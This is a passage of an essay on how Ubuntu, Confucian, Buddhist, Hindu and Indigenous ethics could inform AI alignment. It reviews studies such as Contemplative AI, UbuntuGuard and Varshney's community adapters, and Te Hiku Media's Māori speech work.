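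Wiredu wanted a system without parties competing for power, and some readers fear that this would become a one-party state, which several African leaders defended after independence. Wiredu rejected one-party rule because it suppresses dissent, and he wanted people to remain free to form political associations. Ani (2020) still objects that a country should give up parties and elections only if it has something that produces better and more moral leadership. Likewise, a builder should keep the vote as a fallback. The meeting could have a closing date, followed by a secret ballot, and the builder could publish the losing side's objections.

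### Roles, ritual and soup

Confucian ethics begins with a person's *roles*, such as daughter, younger brother, friend or official. Each role comes with standards, and people become good by learning to live up to them. Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont, who call this "role ethics", hold that a person is the sum of the roles they live, with no separate self behind them. Other scholars think this goes too far. Confucius himself says in the *Analects*, the collection of sayings attributed to him, that an army can lose its general but even a common man cannot be robbed of his will. The disagreement resembles the one between Menkiti and Gyekye.

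A right act fulfils the role with humaneness and good judgment, as well as in the proper form. Confucius complains in the *Analects* that people think they are good children if they feed their parents, when they also feed their dogs and horses and show their parents no more respect. *Ritual* (*li*) gives respect a form that others can recognise, and it covers everyday manners as well as funerals. Practising it is also supposed to train the feelings behind it. The forms are not absolute. The philosopher Mencius said that a man who would not pull his drowning sister-in-law out of the water was a wolf, even though ritual at the time forbade them to touch hands.

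In Confucian ethics, people settle conflicts by aiming for *harmony*, which an ancient chronicle, the *Zuo Commentary*, compares to soup. A cook balances vinegar, salt and plums against fish and meat. Nobody would want to eat a soup made by adding water to water. In the same passage, a minister explains that a good adviser points out what is wrong with a plan the ruler approves, whereas a flatterer repeats the ruler's opinion. Confucius similarly said that the exemplary person seeks harmony and not sameness.

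The soup analogy suggests that a builder should choose reviewers who can each add something different, such as a carer, an old man who depends on his children, and a woman who left home at twenty. A reward model that averages their scores could lose what each was chosen to contribute. The analogy also suggests rewarding an assistant for disagreeing politely with its user when there is good reason to, because an assistant that only repeats the user's opinion adds nothing to it.

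Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher of technology, has argued for years that Confucian ideas of harmony, ritual and the person belong in debates about technology. In *Rituals and Machines* (2019), he takes up the worry that people will lose moral skills as machines replace their dealings with one another. If people become good by practising ritual with others, designers should pay attention to the practice that a machine replaces. Suppose a user moves abroad and has an assistant write to their grandmother every Sunday. The messages may be warmer than anything the user would have written, but the user may gradually forget how to be a grandchild. Wong's argument does not settle whether people do lose such skills, which is a question for psychologists. But a developer could easily have the assistant suggest a phone call, or ask what the user wants to tell her before drafting a message.

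### The job abroad again

Both traditions would have the assistant learn more before it advised the user. They would also change what it tried to find out.

| | Ubuntu, in Metz's version | Confucian ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Opening questions | What does your grandmother want? Who has looked after whom in your family? | Who in the family is closest to her? What has each of you already taken on? |
| Whom to consider | Anyone who shares a life with her, perhaps including a neighbour | The user, the mother, the grandmother and any siblings, each with different duties |
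| If the mother insists | Look for a plan that both can accept without pressure | Disagree with her respectfully, and more than once if necessary |
| If the user leaves | Stay part of the family's life and share the cost of care | Tell them where you are going and when you will be back, and keep up calls and festivals |

Reply B, which starts from family duty, is closer to both traditions than reply A, but neither tradition supports it without qualification. Metz's principle requires that people share a life freely. A user who stays because the mother has threatened never to speak to them again has given in to pressure, and the resentment may harm the relationship that staying was meant to protect. Taking the job could also be an act of solidarity if the salary would pay for a nurse. But Metz would not let the assistant talk the user out of staying just because the user would lose more than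 the grandmother would gain.

The *Analects* tells people not to travel far while their parents are alive and, if they do travel, to have a definite destination. The first half sounds like B, but the second half accepts that some children will go and tells them how to do so considerately. The *Classic of Filial Piety* adds that a son must speak up when his father is about to do wrong, and that merely following orders does not make him a good son. The grandmother's own children also normally have a closer duty to her than her grandchildren do, so the assistant might ask what the mother and her siblings intend to do.

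Reply A reminds the user that the mother is entitled to her wish but the decision is the user's. In both traditions this would fall short, because the user would need to work out the decision with other people, even if the user has to make the final choice alone.

The two traditions would give different answers if the grandmother was cruel. Metz reports that African thinkers used to rank duties by blood, but now more often rank them by how long and how closely people have lived as a community. By that standard, a grandmother who never took any interest in the user would have a weak claim. A Confucian would be more reluctant to excuse the user from duties to her. The legendary ruler Shun remained devoted to parents who tried to kill him. But he married without telling them, because they would have refused, and Mencius defended him for it. An assistant that followed Shun's example would help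 the user look after a difficult grandmother, but would not expect the user to ask her permission to take the job.

The conversation also exposes people who are not in it. A user who describes the grandmother's dementia is disclosing her medical history. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) identifies privacy as an area where Ubuntu changes the analysis. Most data rules rely on the consent of the person who supplies the data. If data are relational, that person's consent cannot justify using facts about everyone they know. An assistant built on this view would ask only for the details it needed and would not store the grandmother's diagnosis just because the user had consented.

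### What researchers have built

Most work on Ubuntu and AI still consists of proposals. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests extending AI with social and collective reasoning. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) proposes applying Ubuntu by involving the communities a model will serve in how developers collect and govern its data. In *Why Africa Needs an Ubuntu-Inspired AI Framework*, Primus (2026) announced a scorecard that would rate deals between African institutions and foreign AI companies on ownership, skills, control of data, governance, and social and economic benefit. These criteria give a ministry clear questions to ask about a deal, but Primus described the scorecard as forthcoming and gave no results from using it.

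*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested models that check conversations for violations of safety rules, but it did not test Ubuntu ethics. The work started from questions that 155 experts in six African countries wrote for a Google project to expose harmful behaviour. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for each question, two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules, and Google Translate translated everything into African languages. The final test had 2,307 cases in ten languages.

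Of the 15 models, 14 did worse outside English, most by a wide margin, while PolyGuard did slightly better. An F1 score of 100 means that a model caught every violation and raised no false alarms. Llama 3.3 scored 98.5 when both the rules and the conversation were in English, 87.6 when only the conversation was in an African language, and 76.5 when both were. One specialised model fell from 95.1 to 52.0. Translation errors may explain some of this, since only four native speakers checked the machine translations, reading 20 cases each. The benchmark is useful evidence that a safety filter that works in English may fail in Igbo. It doesn't test whether a model reasons in the spirit of Ubuntu, because the models only had to apply rules that GPT-5 had written.

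A test of "Confucianism" has a similar problem. *PICACO* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that searches for an instruction to steer a model towards several values at once, without retraining it. The paper tests the method on three older models with five sets of values. The Confucian set consists of benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, taken from a standard psychological list. Two other models scored the answers to 800 questions on a scale of 1 to 5. The method outperformed several recent alternatives overall, so it may well be good at balancing values. But the Confucian set contains no roles or ritual, and it includes conformity, which is close to the sameness that Confucius contrasted with harmony. A model that told the user to obey the mother could score well on it.

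*Alignment Is Not Enough* proposes a framework called "Relate", which comes from a different tradition: it draws on feminist and posthumanist thought and, by the paper's own account, mainly on Western philosophy. The framework sorts relationships between people and machines into four tiers: using a tool, using a system that adapts to its user, forming an emotional bond with a system that remembers and mirrors feelings, and forming a deep bond with a system sold as a companion. The developer's obligations grow with each tier. At the top, they include giving users notice and support before changing a companion's personality.

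The evidence for Relate is thin. Two researchers judged whether seven governance documents, including the EU's AI Act, met five criteria, and they agreed on 91 per cent of the judgments about whether a provision was present. The documents averaged 0.08 out of 1 for relationships and 0.82 for bias, which was not one of the five criteria. Low scores on the criteria were to be expected, since most of them were topics that Relate was designed to cover. The paper also applies the framework to three past cases and includes a sample assessment of the companion app Replika as it was before February 2023, but such dangers are easier to spot in hindsight than before a launch. Nobody has yet validated a way to assign systems to tiers, and the assessments and protocols remain proposals.

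Relate would still require the developer to watch for emotional dependence in a user who discusses the family with the same assistant every evening. Someone working from Ubuntu or Confucian ethics would also want to know whether the user used to spend those evenings with the grandmother.

### Who ends up staying at home

Gender is a serious problem for both traditions. A family that talks until it agrees, or in which everyone fulfils a role, may reliably conclude that a daughter should stay. The University of Cape Town reports that Mensah and van Wynsberghe criticise patriarchal readings of Ubuntu for reproducing the marginalisation of women. They rework Ubuntu with African feminist ethics, which focuses on who does the caring and who bears the burdens, such as women farmers displaced by the mines that supply AI hardware. Classical Confucians gave husbands and wives different functions, and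 later orthodoxy placed wives under their husbands' authority. The philosopher Li-Hsiang Lisa Rosenlee has defended a Confucian feminism, arguing that humaneness and self-cultivation are open to women and do not depend on that hierarchy.

These replies show that a person can hold either view without subordinating women, but a language model may still learn to subordinate them from centuries of texts that did. A builder can easily check this by sending the grandmother question a few hundred times each from a grandson and a granddaughter, with everything else the same. If the assistant advises the granddaughter to stay more often, it has learned who usually does the work, and the builder should correct it. The same check works for elder and younger siblings, although a Confucian might defend some difference there.

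Dissenters have a related complaint, because people in power often call for harmony to silence them. Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, compare the AI principles of a Chinese government committee with those of an EU expert group. The Chinese list begins with "harmony and friendship", which Fung and Etienne trace to a Confucian ideal of balance, achieved by controlling extreme passions to avoid conflict. They also say China bans disinformation because it tends to spread discord, and note that Chinese privacy rules restrict companies but leave the state with full access to personal data. When censors delete a post, Chinese internet users joke that it has been "harmonised".

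A Confucian can answer that, by the standard of the *Zuo Commentary*, censorship produces sameness and the critic serves harmony. That is a convincing interpretation of the tradition, but it offers little protection to a user whose government prefers another. A builder who writes "promote harmony" into an assistant's principles should therefore also state that the assistant may report criticism of the authorities and of its own developer. Tests can also mix a culture's values with its government's rules. *ABench* (2026) measures models against the "regulatory and cultural expectations" of one region, so a model could score well overall by being careful about the law without understanding the culture.

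### Yilma's doubts about Ubuntu

Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, questions whether Ubuntu can serve as an African ethics of AI. Writers list its values as solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus, which are too general to guide a developer and are not especially African. The idea is also less widespread than its supporters suggest. Definitions of African ethics tend to leave out north Africa, and even South Africa dropped Ubuntu from its final constitution after mentioning it in the interim one of 1993. Yilma also looked for Ubuntu in the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. None of them names it, and only Benin's comes close, with a list of concepts that includes people, the planet, peace and solidarity.

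The survey of strategies is the weakest part of the case against Ubuntu as an ethical theory. It covers five countries, because Yilma included only strategies available in English. It also reflects officials' choices about what to write, such as Mauritius's use of Western policies as its benchmark. If a government's strategy doesn't mention Ubuntu, that is good evidence that the idea has little influence there, but not that it is wrong.

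Ubuntu's leading defenders have not replied directly to Yilma, though some of their earlier work bears on the criticism. Metz does not require that all Africans, or only Africans, hold a value for it to count as African. Nor does he think a value is right for a society because most of its members accept it. He expects any long-standing philosophical tradition to contain some insight, and he tries to persuade readers anywhere. His household robot example also shows that an African principle can guide a developer's decisions. But many people who have never heard of Ubuntu would save their mother before a visitor, which supports Yilma's complaint that Ubuntu's content is not distinctive.

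University of Cape Town accepts much of the complaint about vagueness. It finds that writers often praise care and interdependence without showing how Ubuntu would change a decision. Yilma proposes that Africans define the principles they want and specify how these apply to AI. Developers would then need to ask people about their values rather than assume them. A team in Durban has good reason to start with Ubuntu and ask local people what they mean by it, while a team in Cairo would do better to start with what people there say when a grandchild wants to leave.

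## Setting the target from Buddhist and Hindu ethics

Ubuntu and Confucian thinkers would have the user weigh the job against what they owe other people. Buddhists instead start by doubting whether people gain much lasting good from getting what they want. If they don't, a system that learns people's preferences more accurately is getting better at the wrong task.

### Craving, no-self and compassion

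According to the early texts, the Buddha taught in his first sermon that suffering comes from craving, a thirst for pleasure, for existence or for non-existence. The Pali word for suffering, *dukkha*, also covers ordinary dissatisfaction. Someone who satisfies a craving feels better for a while, but circumstances change and another craving takes its place. An AI assistant could satisfy each of a user's preferences as they arose and still leave the user no more content than before.

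Buddhists accept some kinds of wanting. A person can want to relieve their grandmother's pain without craving anything. Wanting becomes a problem when someone clings to an outcome and cannot bear things to turn out otherwise.

Buddhists think that clinging rests partly on a mistake about the self. According to the doctrine of *no-self*, experiences have no permanent owner, and what people call a self is a changing collection of bodily states, feelings, perceptions, habits and awareness. Buddhists still use names and expect people to keep promises, so they accept that persons exist in the everyday sense. But they would not regard a utility function as a description of who the user really is. Wanting the job is one passing state among many, and a builder who treats it as fixed may strengthen the desire.

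Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian monk, used the Buddhist doctrine of no-self to argue for compassion. If no self owns a pain, then I have no special reason to relieve my pain just because it is mine, and anybody's pain is a reason to act. The scholar Paul Williams objected that pain makes no sense without somebody who is in pain. A Buddhist can answer that people exist in the everyday sense, but in that sense my pain is also distinct from yours, and Śāntideva wanted to remove that distinction. No-self therefore does not prove that we should have compassion for everyone, though that may still be right.

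Suppose the user wants the job mainly to stop feeling like a failure beside a successful brother. Reply A leaves that wish unquestioned. A Buddhist adviser would ask what the user expects the job to cure, and would ask a similar question of someone who stays at home to keep feeling like a good grandchild. Either user might then let go of the wish after examining it, unlike Elster's fox, who never examined his. Or they might keep to their plan and be less miserable if it failed.

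This does not excuse abandoning one's family in the name of detachment. In another early discourse, the Buddha tells a young householder, Sigāla, to support the parents who once supported him. The monastic rules also require aspiring monks to get their parents' permission.

In an article summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), the philosopher Soraj Hongladarom draws on Buddhist ethics to argue that people should use facial recognition only if they can show that it reduces suffering. Under this rule, a builder cannot justify a product just by showing that customers want it.

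### Four principles for a machine

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, propose what they call Contemplative AI. They expect rules imposed from outside to fail once a system outsmarts the people enforcing them. They would rather give it a way of seeing the world from which good conduct follows, and they take four principles mainly from Buddhism:

- *Mindfulness* is continuous, non-judgmental attention to one's own mind. An AI system would watch its reasoning for biases and new subgoals before acting on them.
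- *Emptiness* means that nothing has a fixed essence, including beliefs and goals. The system would treat its objectives as provisional.
- *Non-duality* means that the boundary between self and others is something the mind constructs. The system would model its own welfare and everyone else's as parts of one process, which should leave it less reason to compete.
- *Boundless care* is concern for the flourishing of all beings, without favourites.

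Laukkonen and colleagues also express the principles mathematically. For emptiness, they add a number α that controls how firmly a system holds its prior beliefs. If s is a possible state of the world and o is what the system observes, their formula leads to the belief

q(s) ∝ p(o | s) × p(s)^α

where p(s) is how likely the system thought s was beforehand, and p(o | s) is how well s explains the observation. Suppose an assistant is 80 per cent sure that the user wants the job, which is odds of 4 to 1. The user then makes a remark that is twice as likely to come from somebody who wants to stay. With α = 1, the odds fall to 2 to 1, so the assistant is still 67 per cent sure. With α = 0.5, the prior odds shrink to 2 to 1 before the remark counts, and the assistant ends up undecided.

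That is a good habit for guesses about a user, but it is riskier for moral commitments. A low α loosens good commitments as well as bad ones, and if an assistant holds "never help anyone poison a neighbour" lightly, a clever user may persuade it to drop the rule. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest a clause that would have a model treat all its directives as "contextually sensitive guidelines rather than fixed imperatives". They rely on boundless care to keep the changing norms directed at reducing suffering. This works only if the system holds on to care more firmly than to everything else, so a builder would have to make at least one exception to emptiness.

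They describe three ways to build such a system: a new architecture, a written charter for Constitutional AI, and training that rewards contemplative steps in a model's reasoning. In their experiments, they tested a fourth, much simpler method, putting the principles in the prompt.

### What the experiments measured

The first experiment used 100 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark of requests designed to draw out harmful replies on subjects such as violent crime, self-harm and defamation. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o answered each request under seven conditions. In the baseline, it saw only the request. In the other six, it also saw instructions based on one of the four principles or on all of them. The principle of emptiness had two versions. One stated the principle, and the other, called "prior relaxation", asked the model to write about its assumptions, the possible harms and the limits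 of its knowledge before answering. GPT-4o then graded every reply from 0 to 100.

| Instructions | Mean score | Gain over baseline | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 59.4 | – | – |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 | 0.33 |
| Prior relaxation | 68.9 | 9.4 | 0.58 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 | 0.62 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 | 0.72 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 | 0.77 |
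| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 | 0.96 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Laukkonen and colleagues report it only for the combined instructions; the other values follow from their means and standard deviations. Every gain except the one for emptiness was statistically significant. Their test treated the conditions as separate groups, although each condition used the same 100 requests. A paired comparison might have detected an effect for emptiness too.

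The gains are large, but it is unclear how much of them concerns safety. Wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance made up 40 per cent of the grade. If the combined instructions had raised each of those three marks by 38 points and changed nothing else, that would account for the whole gain. When a student asked for help cheating in a test, the baseline reply was "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." With the boundless care principle, GPT-4o expressed sympathy and suggested ways to use the hours left before the test. The second reply is better but no safer. The difference did concern harm when the request was for the easiest way to impugn someone's character. The baseline model gave some advice, whereas the model with all four principles proposed a respectful conversation.

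The instructions also included some of the marking criteria. The combined version ended by asking for honesty about uncertainty, care about harm, and compassion, all of which earned marks. The experiment had no equally long prompt that asked for a careful and kind answer without drawing on Buddhism. The prior relaxation prompt comes closest, because most of its questions could appear in any ethics course, and it achieved about three fifths of the combined version's gain.

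In a second experiment, a model played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Most of the contemplative prompts increased cooperation and the players' joint score. Ordinary prompts can also increase cooperation. Phelps (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 cooperated more than in a control condition when prompted to be altruistic or cooperative, and less when prompted to be selfish or competitive.

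Both contemplative experiments therefore show an effect of prompting. Nobody retrained the model, so its behaviour would return to the baseline without the instructions, and an opposite instruction might push it the other way. To show a change of values, researchers would have to train one model on the four principles and another on an equally long secular charter, then test both without special prompts, in unfamiliar situations, with human graders who did not know which was which. Laukkonen and colleagues themselves want new benchmarks, because existing ones measure outward behaviour and not, for instance, a system's willingness to revise its beliefs.

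### May a machine judge what people want?

In one AILuminate request, a man asked for psychological tricks to stop his girlfriend from leaving him. With all four principles in its prompt, GPT-4o explained that grasping at a relationship increases suffering, and suggested that he observe his fear without acting on it. Few people would object to this response, since he was planning to manipulate her. But the user with the job offer has done nothing wrong and did not ask for an examination of their ambition. It would be paternalistic for an assistant to decide that the ambition is mere craving, because it would be replacing the user's view of a good life with its own.

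Laukkonen and a different group of co-authors discuss this danger in a later paper, *Positive Alignment*. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their own longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. They would let people choose a system that simply follows instructions.

A Buddhist can give a similar answer. The *Dhammapada*, a collection of the Buddha's sayings, states that nobody can purify another person. People let go of a craving by seeing for themselves what it does to them, so an assistant that manipulated a user out of a wish would not achieve the Buddhist aim. The assistant could instead ask once what the user hopes the job will change and, if the user still wants to go, help with the visa.

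The tradition also contains a defence of deception. In the *Lotus Sutra*, a father sees his house on fire with his children playing inside. They ignore his warnings, so he lures them out by promising toy carts that he does not have. The sutra does not count this as lying, because he was using *skilful means*. The story is weak support for designing an assistant to trick users for their own good. The father could see the fire, but an assistant that has read three sentences about a family has no comparable knowledge, and most of its users are older than the children in the story.

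A user's contentment can also benefit other people. An employer's assistant might help badly paid staff let go of their attachment to a pay rise. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that people can misuse contemplative insights, and that companies may call a product compassionate just to sell it. A developer could guard against this by forbidding an assistant to suggest that users give up a wish when the company running the assistant would have to pay to grant it.

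### Dharma and the charge of absolutism

On non-duality, Laukkonen and colleagues cite the Hindu sage Ramana Maharshi alongside Buddhist writers. But the two traditions disagree about the self. Many Hindus believe in the *ātman*, an individual essence that persists from one life to the next, while Buddhists deny that it exists. Varshney explains *dharma* as the right conduct that helps the ātman towards freedom from rebirth. An adviser who thinks in these terms will focus less on how attached the user is to a wish and more on which duties are the user's own.

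Hindu thinkers divide dharma into two kinds. *Sādhāraṇa-dharma* consists of duties common to all, such as not harming living beings and telling the truth. *Viśeṣa-dharma* consists of duties particular to a context, which depend on someone's station, skills, family and relationships. A soldier may believe in non-violence and still kill enemy soldiers in battle, and a doctor may believe in truthfulness and still lie to a patient to spare them a shock. Some particular duties have no connection with the common ones.

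The user might therefore have different duties as a grandchild, as the eldest sibling and as a borrower, and an assistant would need to find out what they are. Varshney reports that the Hindu ideal treats favouring one's own people as selfish. On that reading, the user should care for the grandmother because that is a grandchild's duty, not because she is dearer than other old women. Metz, by contrast, would put family first, at least by default.

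Varshney uses the distinction to criticize companies that align one model for everybody as though their own ethics were correct everywhere. He calls this colonial habit *moral absolutism*. Vendors of human feedback make their workers apply the company's values, sometimes by withholding pay. A company's written constitution presents its principles as universal, and the communities that use the model cannot challenge those principles. He makes the same criticism of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Anthropic drew on for an early constitution.

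A principle can apply to everyone and still require different acts in different situations, as non-violence does for a soldier and a shopkeeper. Hindu ethics also has such universal principles, so a company is not absolutist just because it publishes some. The charge of absolutism fits better when the company alone decides what its principles require in each setting, and the people who live there cannot change its decision.

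### An adapter for each community

Varshney proposes an architecture that would let communities make those decisions:

1. Start with an open base model, whose weights anyone can download and retrain.
2. Collect a community's values in the form in which it expresses them, such as stories or regulations, and turn them into training data.
3. Use the data to train a small *adapter*, an addition that changes the model's behaviour and leaves the base model as it was.
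4. Put the adapter in a public library, where others can use, criticise and revise it.
5. Describe the situation in which someone is using the model, including people's needs, goals, beliefs and relationships.
6. Have a program called an orchestrator read this description and the user's message, and choose one adapter or a combination.

The adapters use a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. One layer of a language model might contain a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 17 million in all. LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two much thinner tables:

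W′ = W + BA

If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the community trains only 65,536 numbers, or 1 for every 256 in W. Varshney chose this method because most communities could not afford RLHF or full retraining. The orchestrator can also switch adapters from one message to the next, or add several together.

Adding adapters together does not settle a conflict between them. Suppose a hospital's adapter favours telling patients their diagnosis, and a community's adapter favours telling the eldest son first. A model with half of each might give an evasive answer that satisfies neither. Varshney suggests that the orchestrator could learn to handle such choices with a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that tries options in different situations, gets a score each time, and gradually favours whatever has scored well. For conflicts, he suggests a version that learns from comparisons between two options.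 Somebody has to make those comparisons, so the builder is again asking people which of two replies is better and deciding whose answers count.

He also proposes *reflective equilibrium*, in which people argue about general values and particular cases and revise both until they fit together. This is closer to the Hindu habit of debate that he admires, but he knew of no AI research that had tried it.

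When Varshney published the design in 2024, only some of the parts existed. Developers already used open models and LoRA. LoraHub, a library of adapters, was available but not popular. Researchers had demonstrated a bandit orchestrator in earlier alignment work, but not with a language model. Nobody had a dependable way to extract values from stories full of metaphor, or a benchmark for harms specific to one context. Varshney notes that karma, which rewards people for following their dharma, does not help with testing because the tradition does not usually explain how the scoring works.

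He and colleagues at IBM described the technical side in a companion paper, *Alignment Studio* (2024). Their main example is a chatbot that follows its company's code of business conduct. A company has written rules and managers with the authority to interpret them, but a village may have neither, or may have several people who each claim that authority.

### Ambedkar's objection

B. R. Ambedkar came from a Dalit family and chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution. In *Annihilation of Caste* (1936), he argued that caste divides labourers as well as labour, and ranks them by birth whatever their talents. He thought Hindus observed caste because their scriptures taught that it was a duty, so reformers had to attack the scriptures' authority. In his view, what Hindus called dharma was mostly a mass of commands that differed by class, and he wanted a religion of principles that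 applied to everybody.

Varshney recommends Hindu ethics for AI because it is not universal and does not rely on commandments. Ambedkar argued that it does rely on commandments, and he considered its lack of universality to be the injustice. Mohandas Gandhi replied to him that scripture, properly understood, gives every hereditary calling equal worth, the sweeper's as much as the priest's. Even if all Hindus had believed this, a sweeper's daughter would still not have been free to choose other work.

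Varshney thinks people can separate caste from the rest of the tradition, and many Hindus have done so. Training an adapter does not make that separation for them, as one of his examples shows. In the *Mahābhārata*, a tribal youth named Ekalavya asks the royal teacher Droṇa to teach him archery. Droṇa refuses, so Ekalavya practises in front of a statue of him and becomes the best archer in the world. Droṇa then demands Ekalavya's right thumb as a teacher's fee, and Ekalavya cuts it off. Varshney uses the story to warn that open technology is worth little if it costs too much to use. Others have admired Ekalavya as a model student, and many Dalit and tribal readers see a teacher using a student's duty to keep him in his place. An adapter trained on the story could learn any of these lessons, depending on who wrote the training examples.

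The common duties might limit what adapters can teach, but non-violence and truthfulness are not enough, because Hindus professed both for centuries while practising untouchability. A builder would have to add a rule that everyone has equal standing, whatever their birth, and let no adapter override it. Ambedkar wanted a universal principle of this sort, but it would be hard to enforce, since anyone who can download an open model can retrain it to ignore the rule.

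### The member who disagrees

Ambedkar became a Buddhist in 1956, and several hundred thousand Dalits converted with him. Suppose the user with the job offer is a granddaughter of two of those converts and lives in a mostly Hindu village. Her surname, language and address would be the same if her grandparents had never converted. An orchestrator that inferred her community from these details would probably choose the village's adapter and advise her according to duties her family rejected seventy years ago.

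In Varshney's proposal, the community supplies the adapter and the orchestrator selects it, but he gives no rule for a member who objects. Village leaders have an interest in keeping her under their rules. If the company that runs the assistant decides for her, it does what he accuses current providers of doing. She is the best person to decide which adapter is used to advise her, though this gives her no authority over her mother or grandmother. A builder could show her which adapter is active and let her change it without telling anyone, but even that may fail if her father owns the phone.

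If she turned the adapter off, she would still get other people's values, those of whoever trained the base model. She needs alternatives, and LoRA is cheap enough that a few Ambedkarite Buddhists could train an adapter on Ambedkar's writings and their own families' stories. They would not need the village's permission to publish it.

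## Setting the target from Indigenous and Latin American thought

The granddaughter and the village leaders may disagree about who decides for her, but a builder can interview all of them. Some Indigenous thinkers would add parties that nobody can interview in the usual way, such as a river, an ancestor or a child not yet born. Learning from preferences can give a river some weight, because people can care about it. But if 40 annotators want it left alone and 60 want a dam, only the preferences of those 40 count toward protecting it. These thinkers hold that people owe something to the river itself, and would still owe it if all 100 wanted the dam.

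### Taro, stones and machines

In *Making Kin with the Machines*, Lewis, Arista and colleagues (2018) respond to a manifesto by Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, who had written approvingly of designing AI around human well-being. They argue that "man is neither height nor centre of creation" and propose treating AI systems as kin rather than as tools or slaves. They also stress that there is no single Indigenous way of knowing and that they do not speak for their communities. Three of the four wrote separate parts, drawing on Hawaiian, Plains Cree and Lakota thought.

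The historian Noelani Arista starts from a Hawaiian story about Hāloa, a stillborn child whose buried body grew into the taro plant. His parents gave their next child the same name, so taro is an elder brother as well as a food. Hawaiians still avoid arguing when poi, a paste of pounded taro, is on the table. Arista connects such stories with *pono*, a correct and beneficial balance judged by the health of both land and people. She thinks it makes little sense to reduce pono to one measure. A builder who agreed would report a system's effects on users, land and later generations separately, so that a gain in one could not hide a loss in another.

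The artist Archer Pechawis explains that the Plains Cree language divides things into animate and inanimate, and that some things can change category. A toy is animate while a child plays with it. Both kinds belong to *wahkohtowin*, the circle of kinship. When Pechawis asked the Cree language keeper Keith Goulet whether an AI could join it, Goulet began by working out how to address one, for instance as *nisîmis*, a younger sibling. But when Pechawis gave a dinner party, most of the Native guests opposed the idea, some vehemently. Pechawis fears a rogue machine less than AI that serves governments and companies according to the values behind the genocide of Indigenous peoples. He would like Indigenous developers to write programming languages based on their own concepts, though he expects them to produce only a tiny fraction of the world's AI.

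The artist Suzanne Kite writes that her Lakota grandfather speaks of stones as ancestors who see, know and want to help. She argues that because computers contain mined minerals, anyone who forms a relationship with an AI also forms one with the mines. The *huŋká*, the Lakota ceremony for making someone a relative, requires presents and a feast. By that standard, an AI builder should find out where the metals came from and what the people and land there received in return.

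*Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (Lewis, 2020) reports the results of two workshops in Hawaiʻi with 35 invited participants from New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific, most of them Indigenous. The group wrote seven guidelines, under which developers should work with a specific community, answer to that community first, base governance on its protocols, and respect its control of its data. They should also support relationships between humans and non-humans, recognise their own cultural assumptions, and consider harm at every stage from mining to disposal.

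The guideline on harm is the hardest to follow because its core rule is to do no harm, and copper mining always harms something. A builder could still publish the damage at each stage and ask people who live near the mine whether any terms would make it acceptable. Control of data is more practical, and a Māori organisation has already worked out how to do it.

### How Te Hiku Media gathered its recordings

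Te Hiku Media is a radio station and technology developer in the far north of New Zealand. According to its own account, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, it belongs collectively to five *iwi*, or tribes: Ngāti Kurī, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. In 2013, Te Hiku met elders and other native speakers, who confirmed that its purpose was to pass on the Māori spoken in their region. Transcribing its thousands of hours of archived audio by hand was slow, so it decided to teach computers the language.

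A speech recogniser learns from recordings matched with text. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* describes how Te Hiku's staff first explained the project to elders and asked them to read phrases aloud. They then needed many more voices, including those of children and people learning Māori. *Chicken-and-egg problem* (2022) reports that they offered $5,000 to the community group that submitted the most recordings, and contacted everyone from performing-arts troupes to canoe-racing teams. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and the project collected about 310 hours of speech. Te Mihinga Komen, who recorded 4,000 phrases, recalled that Te Hiku promised to act as guardian of the recordings while contributors kept ownership of their audio.

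The prize helped, but a technology company could have offered a larger one. Te Hiku had been broadcasting to these communities for almost thirty years, and people trusted it with their voices.

Te Hiku's community also has a say in whether a finished model is good enough. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Te Hiku's team, describes a new version that made fewer errors overall but mishandled a feature of Far North speech. Many native speakers there pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo" but keeps its usual spelling. The new model sometimes wrote *whakamua* (forward) as "haka mua", which is gibberish. The language specialists rejected this, and the team held the model back. The model had also started confusing two small grammatical words, *ko* and *kua*, but the team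 would have released it with that fault because the sentences still made sense.

The engineers suspected that 930 extra hours of English had taught the model to write every "h" sound as "h". They added about 90 hours of Māori with more regional variation and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. This fixed the problem and reduced the error rate further.

An average error rate counts all wrong words equally, much as a reward model gives every click the same weight. Te Hiku's specialists could reject a model for one kind of error. A developer of AI assistants could let a panel of carers block a version that scored better on average but gave bad advice about dementia. This veto would be more controversial than Te Hiku's, because people may disagree about what a grandchild owes a grandparent even when they agree on how to spell *whakarongo*.

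### What the community can refuse

Te Hiku considers itself the *kaitiaki*, or guardian, of the recordings rather than their owner. *Kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, involves duties to ancestors and descendants as well as to living speakers. The Māori technologist Amber Craig similarly describes information as a living treasure with its own genealogy (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*).

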